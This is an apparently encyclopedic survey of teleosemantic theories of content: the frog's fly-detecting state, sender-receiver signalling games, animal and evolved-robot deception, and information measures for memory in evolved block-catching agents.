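Neander defends producer-based teleosemantics, which bases content on the functions of the system that produces the representation. A visual system can have the function of *responding* to something, which for her means that the thing causes the system to go into a certain state. Frogs whose eyes responded to small, dark, moving things got more to eat, so selection favoured that response. It could not have favoured a response to nutritional value, because no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to it. X therefore represents a small, dark, moving thing. The kimu represent red for the same reason.

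Light patterns and retinal images also cause X, so she adds a condition that rules them out as its content. Selection favoured frogs that responded to certain light patterns *because* this was a means of responding to the objects that reflected the light, not the other way round. On her theory, the content is therefore the object, which is the end that the other responses serve. Critics have questioned whether this condition fits with the rest of her theory. Peter Schulte thinks that it does, but argues that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, possibly including smell.

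The obvious drawback of Neander's theory is that it implies a frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so X is correct, even though the frog gets no food. But the theory still allows for error. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and in those cases X misrepresents. A theory of content has to make error possible, but it is hard to see why it must count the pellet case as an error.

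Neander defends her answer mainly by appeal to vision science. Researchers who study animal vision usually suppose that it represents an object's surface features first and works out anything else from those. But on Millikan's account, the frog's visual system seems to represent food without ever representing anything small or dark. Schulte argued in *How Frogs See the World* (2012) that an empirical test should replace appeals to intuition about such cases. He and Neander both conclude that Millikan's contents are the wrong ones for theories of perception. This is a good reason to prefer Neander's answer for explaining how the frog's eye works, but it's less clear that it shows what X means to the rest of the frog.

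Neander intended her theory for sensory states. Tomorrow's events can't cause today's thoughts about them, so her theory needs to be combined with another account to cover such thoughts. Millikan's theory covers maps, bee dances and beliefs all in the same way, which is a considerable advantage if it works.

### Looking for something in between

Papineau has given two answers. In 1998 he held that content is indeterminate in animals that don't have separate beliefs and desires. If a person goes to the fridge because she wants food, she succeeds when she gets food, and that helps to settle the content of her belief about the fridge. The frog has no such desire to help settle what its state represents. By 2016 he had abandoned this view and applied the schema behind the recipe to simple states too, taking the system's specific, most immediate function as the end.

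Papineau's rule for finding a mechanism's specific function rules out survival and reproduction for the frog's tongue mechanism, because they depend on many other organs. If the frog can't digest a good fly, its gut has failed. But the rule doesn't seem to settle whether the tongue mechanism's specific function is to deliver food to the gut or just to deliver any small passing thing. If it delivers a pellet, one could say that the tongue worked properly and the eye failed, or that both worked properly. Papineau's consumer-based approach favours *food* as the content.

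Nicholas Agar suggested including every property that helped to explain past success, so that X means *there is small, dark, moving frog food here*. This gives one content instead of several, but Artiga objects that a theory must also give believable contents. As Neander had remarked, a theory on which every mental state represents *today is Tuesday* would have no problem with indeterminacy. Agar's content is much more believable than that, but including every such property soon turns it into *small, dark, moving, unpoisoned, digestible food*, and no biologist describes a frog's brain that way.

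Martínez proposes to build the content out of these properties without listing them. Selection for X required properties the frog could detect, properties that were useful to it, and something in the world that kept these properties together. Flies' reproduction keeps them together, because small, dark, edible flies produce more small, dark, edible flies. Some philosophers of science think many natural kinds are just clusters of properties that an underlying mechanism holds together. If they are right, the facts that make X useful also pick out a kind, and X means *there is a fly here*.

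I find no other proposal that explains so neatly why both sets of properties seemed relevant.

However, the proposal requires the frog's prey to belong to a single kind. Real frogs eat beetles, spiders and worms as well as flies, and no single process of reproduction keeps the properties of all these prey together. Artiga also favours *fly* for the simplified frog. He thinks Millikan's emphasis on consumers solves the horizontal problem but not the vertical one, since being nutritious, being small and being a fly can each be part of a good explanation of the consumer's success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his solution combines Martínez's approach with hers and extends it to states that don't represent natural kinds. On both men's answers, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes an error. If its ancestors ate only flies, it also makes an error when it snaps at a nourishing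 beetle, which is a less welcome result.

### Describing and directing at once

The candidates so far all describe how things are, but X also makes the frog do something. Millikan calls a state that both describes and directs a pushmi-pullyu representation, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. On her account, X has the descriptive content *there is food at that place now* and the directive content *catch it*. A directive content is an effect that the state has the function of producing through its consumer. A descriptive content is a condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the usual way, but it can hold even if the tongue misses.

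She introduced such states because an animal can use a purely descriptive state only by combining it with a goal, and a purely directive state only by combining it with facts. Combining them takes inference, which a frog presumably doesn't need to catch a fly. A state that both describes and directs can lead directly to action.

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014) that this idea, combined with the core of the standard theory, makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu. On the standard theory, every representation has a consumer with a function. The condition under which the consumer succeeds gives the state a descriptive content, and what the consumer is supposed to do in response seems to give it a directive content. A person's belief that Paris is in France would then be an instruction as well as a description. A label that applies to every representation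 can't mark what is special about the frog's, and Artiga adds that this consequence undermines one of the main motivations for the idea.

One possible reply is that X has one standard effect, whereas the belief about Paris has no particular effect that it is supposed to produce, because what a person does with it depends on her other beliefs and desires. But the consumer of a belief is presumably whatever mechanism draws conclusions from it, and drawing conclusions is an effect too. A defender of the distinction would have to say which effects count as *directed*, and the standard definition doesn't. Perhaps being a pushmi-pullyu is a matter of degree, and X is near the high end because so little comes between it and the movement of the tongue.

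X's directive content is indeterminate in the same way as its descriptive content. X could direct the frog to eat food, or to strike at a certain place. We therefore can't use the directive content to determine which descriptive content is right.

### How much should a frog's state mean?

The theorists disagree about which snaps are mistakes, as the table shows for the simplified frog whose ancestors ate only flies.

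| Content of X | Who favours it | Snap at a pellet | Snap at an edible beetle | Snap at a poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving thing | Neander | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Frog food | Millikan in 1991 | Error | Correct | Error |
| Small, dark, moving frog food | Agar | Error | Correct | Error |
| Fly | Martínez, Artiga | Error | Error | Correct |

Bergman thinks we may not have to choose a single content. Bergman (2021) compared the frog's indeterminacy to vagueness, as when no exact height makes someone tall. By 2024 he thought these were probably different phenomena, but he still held that a theory could truthfully assign several contents to one state. Each content sets its own standard of correctness, so a snap at a pellet meets one standard and fails another. The contents must be compatible. *Speck* and *insect* can both be true of the same thing, but a theory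 that assigned both *insect* and *no insect* would be useless.

Bergman suggests that the two contents suit different purposes. X is a better indicator of specks than of insects, while snapping makes more sense if there is an insect than if there is only a speck. Someone studying how the frog processes information will therefore prefer *speck*, and someone studying how frogs feed themselves will prefer *insect*. He admits that his bare version of the theory also allows the content *there is an image on the retina*, which almost nobody wants, and he leaves open whether to accept it or restrict the theory to exclude it.

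The content doesn't depend on our interests, though Fodor might answer that it does, which would concede his point. Our interests affect only which content we choose to mention. Specks trigger X in frogs, and food explains why frogs still have X, whatever anyone is studying.

The difference between *speck* and *food* matters for prediction. Predicting whether a frog will snap requires knowing that small, dark, moving things trigger X. Someone who knew only that X meant *food* might expect the frog to refuse pellets and eat dead flies, and would be wrong on both counts. Predicting what will happen to frogs over many generations requires knowing about food. If most of the specks in a pond became poisonous, frogs that could tell the poisonous ones from the edible ones would do better, and the specks' size and darkness would not explain why. The difference between *food* and *fly* changes very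 little. It affects whether we call the snap at a beetle an error, but the frog snaps either way and gets the same meal. *Fly* is somewhat useful for explaining why so many specks are edible.

X's content is determinate enough for error but not enough to settle every case. On all four contents in the table, the brain-damaged frog makes a mistake when it lunges at a hand, and none of them allows X to mean *rain* or *another frog*. Millikan wrote in 2000 that uncertainty about what selection selected for is confined within fairly narrow limits, which is a much milder problem than the indeterminacy some philosophers find in whole systems of belief. *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (Millikan, 2024) returns to the example and objects to the assumption that the success of teleosemantics depends on giving a determinate answer about the frog's optic nerve.

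That assumption would be more reasonable if the frog's indeterminacy spread to human beliefs. Martínez has argued that some of it does, because no ancestor's success could have depended on beliefs about, say, food inside an erupting volcano, so past successes don't settle what such beliefs mean. Bergman is more optimistic, but leaves defending that view for later work.

A more complicated animal might have states with more determinate content. Dretske suggested in 1986 that an animal represents a distant thing, rather than the cues it uses to detect that thing, if it can learn any number of new cues for it. If a frog learned to snap at a sound that came before flies, and to ignore specks that tasted of lead, the triggers of its state would keep changing, but the state's usefulness would still depend on food. *Small, dark, moving thing* would then be a poor description even of what the state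 responds to. Whether learning would also exclude a long list of cues joined by "or" as the content is disputed, but it would give us a reason to choose *food* that we don't have for the ordinary frog.

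## Signalling pairs: content calculated from payoffs

Philosophers disagree about what the frog's signal represents partly because nobody can measure how much each property of a fly contributed to the success of ancestral frogs. In a signalling game, a simple mathematical model of communication, the modeller assigns numbers to such contributions. We can then calculate what a signal represents, if we agree on a formula.

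### Senders and receivers

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in his book *Convention* (1969). One of his examples was the lantern code of the American Revolution, "one if by land, two if by sea". The sexton of a Boston church could see which way the British army was coming, but could only hang lanterns in the tower. Paul Revere, who could see only the lanterns, could prepare the right defence.

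A game of this kind has four ingredients:

- states of the world (S1, S2 and so on), each with a probability
- messages (M1, M2 and so on)
- acts (A1, A2 and so on)
- payoffs, which give what the sender and the receiver each gain from every combination of an act and a state

The sender detects the state and follows a rule for which message to send. The receiver detects only the message and follows a rule for which act to perform. Either rule may be partly random. A pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium if neither party could do better by changing only its own rule. The lantern code is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse code, with one lantern for the sea.

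Lewis assumed that both parties were rational and knew a good deal about each other, so his model took beliefs and intentions for granted. In 1996 Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection. If animals inherit their rules, and animals with higher payoffs leave more offspring, then rules that work well with those already common in the population will spread. Planer and Godfrey-Smith's *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* lists reinforcement learning and imitation of successful neighbours as other processes that can have the same effect. None of these processes requires anyone to intend to communicate. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning only requires an agent to become more likely to repeat whatever has just worked.

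Signalling doesn't always evolve. With two equally likely states, simulated populations can settle into a perfect code. If one state is much more likely, populations often end up with senders who send the same message in both states and receivers who always do what suits the more likely state. A receiver that acts on the messages then does badly, because they carry no information.

### Two lists of numbers

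In the smoke-alarm recipe's terms, the sender is the producer and the receiver is the consumer. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) argue in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that a message between them can have two kinds of content. Each is a list of numbers, one for every state, that add up to one.

A message's *informational content* is the list of the states' probabilities, given that message. If there are four equally likely states and the sender sends M1 only in S2, the informational content of M1 is (0, 1, 0, 0). A message that leaves every probability unchanged has no informational content.

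Skyrms preferred to list how much the message *changes* each probability, measured as log₂(*P(S|M)*/*P(S)*). In the same example, the entry for S2 is log₂(1/0.25) = 2, and the other entries are minus infinity. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, and has no further use for how far the probabilities have moved.

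Informational content depends only on the probabilities of the states and the sender's rule. If the receiver responded to every message with the worst possible act, the informational content would be exactly the same. *Functional content* does depend on what the receiver does, because it measures how far each state helps to explain why both parties keep to their rules. It exists only if some selection process maintains the equilibrium and the receiver responds to the message differently from at least one other message. Shea and colleagues calculate it as follows:

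1. Find the act that would be best for the receiver if there were no messages. Each party's average payoff from that act is its baseline.
2. For each state in which the sender sends the message, work out how much more than its baseline each party gets. If either gets no more than its baseline, the state scores zero.
3. Otherwise, take the smaller of the two gains and multiply it by the probability of the state given the message.
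4. Divide each state's score by the total.

If the receiver always responds to message M with act A, the score for a state S in which both parties gain is:

*score(S)* = *P(S|M)* × min[*sender's payoff(A, S)* − *sender's baseline*, *receiver's payoff(A, S)* − *receiver's baseline*]

If the receiver's response is partly random, the calculation takes the smaller gain for each act and averages these gains, weighted by how often the receiver performs each act. If senders and receivers come from separate populations, their payoffs must first be put on a common scale.

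Step 3 uses the smaller gain to capture the interest the two parties share. The calculation is a version of consumer-based teleosemantics, except that a state can contribute to a message's content by degrees.

Either kind of content can be put into words if its list contains a zero. For example, the list (0.5, 0.5, 0) becomes *S1 or S2*.

### Three states and two messages

The two kinds of content can differ even if the sender and the receiver want exactly the same things. Shea and colleagues illustrate this with a "bottleneck" game, which has three equally likely states but only two messages. Both parties receive the payoff shown:

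| State | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| S2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

At the best equilibrium, the sender sends M1 in S1 and S2, and M2 in S3. The receiver responds to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A3, and never performs A2. The average payoff is (7 + 4 + 10)/3, or 7.

Without messages, the receiver would have to choose one act for all three states. The average payoff would be 11/3 (about 3.7) for A1 or A2 and 12/3 (4) for A3, so the baseline is 4.

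| Message | State | Probability given the message | Payoff | Gain over baseline | Score | Share of functional content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | S1 | 0.5 | 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| M1 | S2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2 | S3 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

M1's informational content is (0.5, 0.5, 0), meaning *S1 or S2*, but its functional content is (1, 0, 0), meaning just *S1*. For M2, both kinds of content are (0, 0, 1).

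Given its functional content, M1 is false whenever the sender sends it in S2, which is half the time. Shea and colleagues seem to overlook this, since they describe a later example as their first in which a message is sometimes false. The falsehood is odd because it arises only from a shortage of messages. The parties have no conflict of interest, and no other pair of rules would serve them better.

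There is good reason to think M1 means *S1*. A1 is the best act in S1, but in S2 the receiver would do better with A2, so S1 explains why the receiver responds to M1 with A1. But S2 helps to explain the *sender's* behaviour, because in S2 sending M1 earns the sender 4 and sending M2 would earn it nothing.

S2 also drops out of M1's content only because its payoff happens to equal the baseline. If A1's payoff in S2 were 4.5 instead of 4, the baseline would still be 4, but the functional content of M1 would be about (0.86, 0.14, 0). The verbal summary would then be *S1 or S2*, so M1 would never be false. The numbers would change only a little, so in cases like this the list is a better guide than the verbal summary.

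The choice of baseline matters too. Suppose we compared each payoff with what the receiver would have earned *in that state* without messages. The gains from M1 would be 5 in S1 and 4 in S2, so its content would be *S1 or S2*, which many people would prefer. But M2 would have no content, because a receiver without messages would perform A3 anyway. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, note that the definition of functional content involves technical choices that could have been made differently, and the baseline is one of them.

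A receiver's habits can also alter what a message represents. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and both parties earn 1 if the act matches the state and nothing otherwise. The sender sends M1 in S1 and S2, and the receiver responds to it with A1 in 60 per cent of cases and A2 in the rest. The baseline is 1/3, and the average payoffs are 0.6 in S1 and 0.4 in S2, which gives M1 a functional content of (0.8, 0.2, 0). If the receiver chose A1 at least two-thirds of the time, M1 would mean only *S1*. Its informational content is (0.5, 0.5, 0) in both cases.

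### A message that is sometimes a lie

Senders and receivers often benefit from different outcomes. In another of Shea and colleagues' examples, adapted from work on animal communication, males signal their quality to females. Mating gives a male a payoff of 2 whatever his quality. It gives the female 2 if his quality is high and 0 if it is low. If they don't mate, each gets 1. A male can send M1, which reduces his payoff by ¼ if his quality is high and by ½ if it is low, or M2, which doesn't reduce it.

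Suppose one male in three is of high quality. In one equilibrium, all the high-quality males and half the low-quality males send M1, while females accept half of the males who send M1 and reject all those who send M2. This is an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing strategy. A low-quality male who sends M1 gets 1.5 on average, minus ½ for sending it, which equals his payoff from sending M2. A female who sees M1 has an even chance of meeting a high-quality male, so her average payoff is 1 whether she mates or refuses.

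M1 has the informational content (0.5, 0.5), which rules nothing out. To find its functional content, we compare payoffs with a baseline, which is what each party would get without messages. Mating would then earn a female only 0.67 on average, so she would always refuse, and both parties would get 1. When a high-quality male sends M1, the female averages 1.5 and he averages 1.25 after the deduction for signalling, so both gain. When a low-quality male sends it, the female averages 0.5, which is below her baseline. The functional content of M1 is therefore (1, 0), or *this male is of high quality*.

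Among 300 males, 100 send a true M1, 100 send a false M1 and 100 send M2. Of the 100 false messages, 50 lead to mating. Shea and colleagues count these as deception, because the false message leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. The other 50 are attempted deception.

Nobody in this example needs to intend anything. On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief, which would exclude fireflies and butterflies. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis explain that many researchers on animal deception instead require the sender to benefit from misleading the receiver. Benefit can distinguish deception from accident just as well as intention does, because if misleading the receiver benefits senders, selection or learning will keep them doing it.

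It is hard to say in what sense the females are misled, though, because at equilibrium they respond as well as they can to the real odds. Fallis and Lewis raise this problem for mimicry in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, where the receiver correctly learns that it is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. If the signal meant only that, mimicry would never involve a falsehood. Functional content avoids this result because only meetings with the real thing explain why receivers respond as they do.

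Skyrms defined deception differently. On his account, a message contains misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. Such a message is deceptive if senders send it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis invent a species to illustrate one of his examples. Its females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, in equal numbers. Terrestrial and amphibious females both do best by mating on the beach, where they get a payoff of 10 and the male gets 8. A male would get 10 with a terrestrial female on dry land or with an amphibious female in the water, but she would then get only 2. Aquatic females can mate only in the water, where both partners get 10.

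At one equilibrium, terrestrial and amphibious females send the same message, and males respond to it by going to the beach. Skyrms calls this deception because an amphibious female's message raises the probability that she is terrestrial, and the male gets a lower payoff than he would if he knew she was amphibious.

Godfrey-Smith replies that the message means *terrestrial or amphibious*, which is true, and that not telling the whole truth isn't lying. The functional content supports him. Without messages, a male would do best by always going to the water, where he would get about 6.7 on average and the female 4. With the shared message, he gets 8 and she gets 10 for both kinds of female, so its functional content is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is never false. On Skyrms's standard, anyone who benefits by telling you less than they know may count as deceiving you, which seems too broad. In *Deception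 as Cooperation*, Martínez similarly objects that Skyrms's theory counts some perfectly cooperative ways of managing a channel as deceptive.

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes between uses of a signal that maintain it and uses that exploit it. If too many low-quality males sent M1, females would stop responding to it. But every use of the message shared by the terrestrial and amphibious females helps to maintain it, so none exploits it.

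### Can probabilities do the work alone?

Skyrms originally hoped to explain meaning without appealing to functions. On his account, a message has *propositional* content, or content that can be put into words, if it reduces the probability of some states to zero. Its content is that one of the remaining states obtains. Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that on this view no message can be false. A false message would have to rule out the actual state, but a message rules out a state only if no one ever sends it in that state. Dretske's notion of indication has the same problem, since it does not allow for error.

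Birch tries to solve the problem without appealing to functions. He considers what a message *would* indicate at the nearest "separating" equilibrium, where each state has its own message. He illustrates this with the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a sender is either needy or healthy and can signal to a relative, who can give it water. Signalling and giving water each carry a penalty for the one who does it. At one equilibrium, needy senders always signal and healthy senders sometimes do. The game has no separating equilibrium with those payoffs, but a small change to them usually creates one at which only needy senders signal. The signal therefore means that the sender is needy, and it is false when a healthy sender uses it.

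Skyrms and Barrett raise a serious problem for Birch's theory as it stands, because they show that the nearest separating equilibrium can give a signal the wrong content. Suppose a sender sends M1 in both S1 and S2, and in S3 sends M3 in 51 per cent of cases and M2 in the other 49 per cent. At the nearest separating equilibrium, the sender would send M2 in S2. The theory therefore implies that M2 means *S2*, although the sender never sends M2 in S2 and often sends it in S3.

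Skyrms and Barrett propose taking a message's content from contexts in which the sender and receiver have the same interests. The word "wolf" means *wolf* because of how people use it when they all want to keep the sheep safe, no matter how often a boy misuses it. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, to eat the males that respond. Receptive *Photinus* females and the males share an interest in mating, so the flash means that there is a receptive *Photinus* female here, and the predator's flash is false. Skyrms and Barrett also calculate the flash's functional content and get the same answer, because both kinds of female gain when a male approaches, but the male gains only if the female is a *Photinus* ready to mate.

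Their proposal doesn't require us to imagine a different game, but it doesn't apply where there are no contexts of common interest. Functional content can be harder to calculate, but it can identify a shared interest even when that interest is only partial. It also answers a worry that led Birch to avoid functions, that the sender of a false signal may be functioning perfectly well. The low-quality males in the mating game are doing what selection favours, but their message is still false because of how it came to be useful to both parties.

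### Missing contents and the choice of states

The formula sometimes gives a signal no functional content. In the mating game, only low-quality males send M2, so its informational content is (0, 1). But females respond to M2 by refusing to mate, which leaves both parties at their baseline payoffs, so it has no functional content. Shea and colleagues suggest that M2 is the absence of a signal, which is reasonable, since sending it doesn't lower the male's payoff and never leads to mating.

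The Philip Sidney game is harder to explain away. It has equilibria at which the signals match the sender's needs perfectly, but sending them lowers the payoffs so much that both parties do worse than they would without signals. These signals have no functional content, because there is no state in which both parties gain. Shea and colleagues consider accepting this result, or comparing the payoffs with those of nearby arrangements instead, but they don't settle the matter.

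Both parties can also benefit from a message but never on the same occasion. In another of their examples, four states are equally likely, and each party would earn 2 without messages. The sender sends M1 in S1 and S2. The receiver's response earns the sender 5 and the receiver nothing in S1, and the reverse in S2. Both average 2.5 from M1, but their shared functional content is undefined. We could give M1 separate contents, *S1* for the sender and *S2* for the receiver, or we could treat S1 and S2 as a single state that is good for both.

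The second option shows that whether a signal is true can depend on how the modeller divides the world into states, which Birch calls the partition problem. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. If leopards and cheetahs are separate states, some of these calls may be false, but if *large cat* is a single state, they are all true. Likewise, if we merge S1 and S2 in the bottleneck game, A1's average payoff in the merged state is 5.5, which is above the baseline, and M1 is always true. Shea and colleagues admit that they have no rule for merging states that avoids turning every case of partial pooling, in which several states share a message, into perfect signalling.

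Birch suggests treating two states as the same if they have identical payoffs whatever anyone does. S1 and S2 would then remain distinct in the bottleneck game, because A1 has a payoff of 7 in one and 4 in the other. But in nature almost any difference in circumstances alters the payoffs slightly, so few real populations would come close to having a message for each state. The same problem arose with the frog, since anyone who builds a model that includes *fly* but not *small, dark, moving thing* has already chosen between them. We can use the formula to work out which of the model's states a message represents, but not to check whether the model includes the right states.

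### Robots that signal with light

In a model on paper, the modeller writes down the possible messages and payoffs. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues used a richer setting, in which signalling had to evolve along with the ability to find food. They simulated colonies of ten robots, which moved on tracks in an arena three metres square, and later tested evolved controllers on real robots. The arena contained a food source and a poison source, which both gave off red light. A robot could tell them apart only by driving over the paper disc underneath. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that others could see.

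A small neural network with ten inputs and three outputs controlled each robot. Two outputs drove the tracks and the third switched the blue light on or off. Each robot's "genome" was a string of 240 bits that set the strengths of the network's 30 connections. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Producing blue light didn't lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food could, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once.

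The researchers started with random genomes and ran 500 generations of selection, mutation and recombination, with 1,000 robots in each generation. They compared four treatments, running each 20 times. Colonies consisted of either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones. The parents of the next generation were either the best 20 per cent of individual robots or all the robots from the best 20 per cent of colonies. The researchers disabled the blue lights in control colonies.

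| Colony members | Selection of | Effect of being able to signal |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colonies | Better performance than without lights |
| Identical | Individuals | Better performance than without lights |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Better performance than without lights |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Worse performance than without lights |

Two codes evolved in the treatment with identical robots and selection of whole colonies. In 12 of the 20 runs, robots tended to light up near the food, and others were attracted to the light. In the other eight, they tended to light up near the poison, and in seven of those runs others avoided the light. The food code worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197 for the poison code, probably because robots could go on signalling while they fed. Even so, none of the 20 runs switched codes during the last 200 generations. A change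 by either senders or receivers alone would have ruined the existing code.

These codes are about as close as a built system comes to a Lewis–Skyrms game. Selection of whole colonies gave senders and receivers the same interests, and the control colonies provide a rough equivalent of the no-signal baseline. Blue light represents *food here* in one group of runs and *poison here* in the other, although the robots have the same lights and sensors. The researchers chose what counted as food and which robots would reproduce, but they didn't choose either meaning, which depends on the code that selection happened to maintain.

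The robots that Floreano and colleagues call deceptive were unrelated to each other and selected as individuals. They tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs, others were attracted to blue light. The researchers suggest that the robots at first flashed at random. Because robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there, so approaching blue light would have helped them find food. Once robots were approaching blue light, they would have benefited from lighting up elsewhere, which kept the food less crowded. In a separate experiment, robots that could flash only at random evolved to approach blue light, which supports the first half of this explanation.

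Each robot has only 30 connection strengths and a brief memory of having touched food or poison, so it cannot plan to give another robot a false belief. Calling the light "deceptive" can only mean that it draws other robots to the wrong place and that selection favoured it for doing so. But it is doubtful that the light was false by Shea and colleagues' definition. Receivers gain from approaching a light near food, whereas senders gain from lighting up away from food, so there may be no state in which both gain. The robots also became less attracted to blue light over the last 200 generations, so they may not have reached an equilibrium.

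We can still call the light false if we consider only the receivers, which were attracted to it because it had been a sign of food. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) offers another justification. It counts a trait as deceptive if the trait's function is to cause a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something else. A robot that lights up alone in a corner partly copies the glow of a crowd at the food. This account requires the receiver to have an internal state that represents food, and the experiment didn't look for one.

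Mitri, Floreano and Keller (*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, 2009) studied unrelated, individually selected robots more closely. To measure how well blue light indicated the direction of the food, they divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by brightness. They recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the next brightest and so on, and calculated the uncertainty, or entropy, *H*, of those four proportions. Their index of information is (*H*max − *H*)/*H*max, where *H*max is the entropy when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. The index runs from 0, when the light gives no information about the food's direction, to 1, when the food always lies in the quarter with the same brightness rank.

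When robots could control when they lit up, the index rose to 0.12 by generation 16. It would have that value if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and was equally likely to be in each of the other three. Robots then evolved to light up less, especially near the food, and by about generation 46 the index had fallen sharply. It never reached zero, and robots were still slightly attracted to blue light at generation 500. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by lighting up at the food and selection against doing so weakened.

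The robots also ended up behaving very differently from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never lit up near the food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

National Geographic reported these results under the title *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, but the paper describes the robots as concealing or suppressing information, which is more accurate. Blue light was still a weak sign of food, so a robot that approached it was more likely to be helped than misled. A robot that stays dark at the food is more like the terrestrial and amphibious females, who benefit by revealing less than they could.

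Krstić argues that an animal can deceive without sending a signal, provided that something about it has the function of misleading others and does mislead them. A dark robot would meet that condition if other robots took darkness as a sign that there was no food nearby. But by the end most robots at the food were dark, so darkness was poor evidence of anything. A robot that missed the food because of it lacked information but had not been misled.

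## Evolved block-catching agents: finding what a memory state is about

A memory carries information from one moment to the next within a single agent. It is harder to tell what a memory represents than what the blue light in the robot colonies represented, because no other agent responds to it. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) evolved simulated agents small enough that every internal state could be recorded, and proposed a way to measure how much of the world those states represent.

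### A task that needs memory

Each agent is in the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid and can move one square left or right at each step. A block two or four squares wide falls from the top, moving one square down and one square sideways at each step. The agent should catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. The grid's left and right edges are joined, so a block that leaves one side comes back on the other.

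The agent has four upward-facing sensors, two on each side of a gap two squares wide. Each sensor detects only whether a block is above it. Only three of the eight patterns the sensors can show reveal the block's size, and no single pattern shows which way the block is moving. The agent therefore needs memory to combine what it senses at different times.

Marstaller and colleagues tried two kinds of controller, each with four sensor nodes, ten hidden nodes and two motor nodes. In the first kind, called a Markov brain, every node is on or off, and logic gates read some nodes and write to others. The second is an artificial neural network, in which nodes add up weighted inputs. In both kinds, the agent's genome, a string of numbers, specified the connections, so mutations could rewire them.

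The researchers ran evolution 200 times for each kind of controller, with 100 agents per population and 10,000 generations per run. They tested every agent in 80 conditions, one for each combination of 20 starting positions, two sizes and two directions. Each correct decision multiplied the agent's score by 1.1, and each mistake divided it by 1.1. Storing information did not in itself affect the score. An agent's chance of being copied was proportional to its score, so an agent with 80 correct decisions was 1.77 times as likely to be copied as one with 77.

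### Information that the sensors leave out

A digital camera's internal states match the scene in front of it very closely, but Marstaller and colleagues don't count this as representation, because the camera only stores what comes in. They therefore measure what internal states add to the sensors. Let *E* be the state of the world, *S* the current state of the sensors, and *M* the state of the hidden and motor nodes. *H* stands for uncertainty in bits, so *H(E|S)* is the uncertainty about the world that remains once we know *S*. Their measure can then be written as:

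*R* = *H(E|S)* − *H(E|S, M)*

Suppose a block is equally likely to be overhead or not, a sensor shows perfectly which it is, and a hidden node copies the sensor. Anyone who knows *S* already knows *E*, so both uncertainties are zero and *R* = 0. A camera scores zero for the same reason, even though it can copy more than ten million bits (Albantakis 2017, *A Tale of Two Animats*).

Suppose a block has passed out of view and was equally likely to be moving left or right. The sensors read the same in both cases, so *H(E|S)* is 1 bit. If a hidden node has recorded the direction, knowing *M* as well removes all the uncertainty, so *R* = 1 − 0 = 1.

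To calculate *R* for the agents, the researchers had to decide which facts about the world to count. They chose four:

- whether any sensor is active
- whether the block is to the agent's left or right
- whether it is small or large
- whether it is moving left or right

If we record the world and the sensors at the same step, the first fact can't contribute to *R*, because the sensor readings already determine it. A later version of the experiment used only the other three facts.

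### What evolved

In 18 of the 200 runs with logic gates, evolution produced an agent that made all 80 decisions correctly. The best neural network made 77 correct decisions. Average *R* rose over the generations in both kinds of agent, but more in those with logic gates. At the end of the runs, the rank correlation between fitness and *R* was 0.55 among the logic-gate agents and −0.10 among the neural networks, which is not significantly different from zero.

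Marstaller and colleagues suspected that their neural networks had difficulty forming memories because each node can compute only one kind of sum. This difficulty can't be a general limitation of neural networks. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, ran a similar task with 64 conditions and 400 runs for each kind of controller. Logic gates reached a perfect score in 154 runs, and a simple recurrent network, which feeds its hidden states back in at every step, reached one in 130.

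A correlation between fitness and *R* doesn't show that the agents used the information, but there is some separate evidence that they did. As the logic-gate agents evolved, their latest sensor readings first became better and then worse at predicting what their motors would do next, while more and more of the motors' activity did not depend on those readings. Some of this activity could have been a delayed reaction to older readings, but the sensors store nothing, so even a delayed reaction has to pass through the internal states.

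The internal states also carried more information about the recent past than about the present. *R* was higher for the state of the world one step earlier than for its current state, rose further at two steps earlier, and fell at three. Marstaller and colleagues point out that an agent needs at least two steps to tell which way a block is moving.

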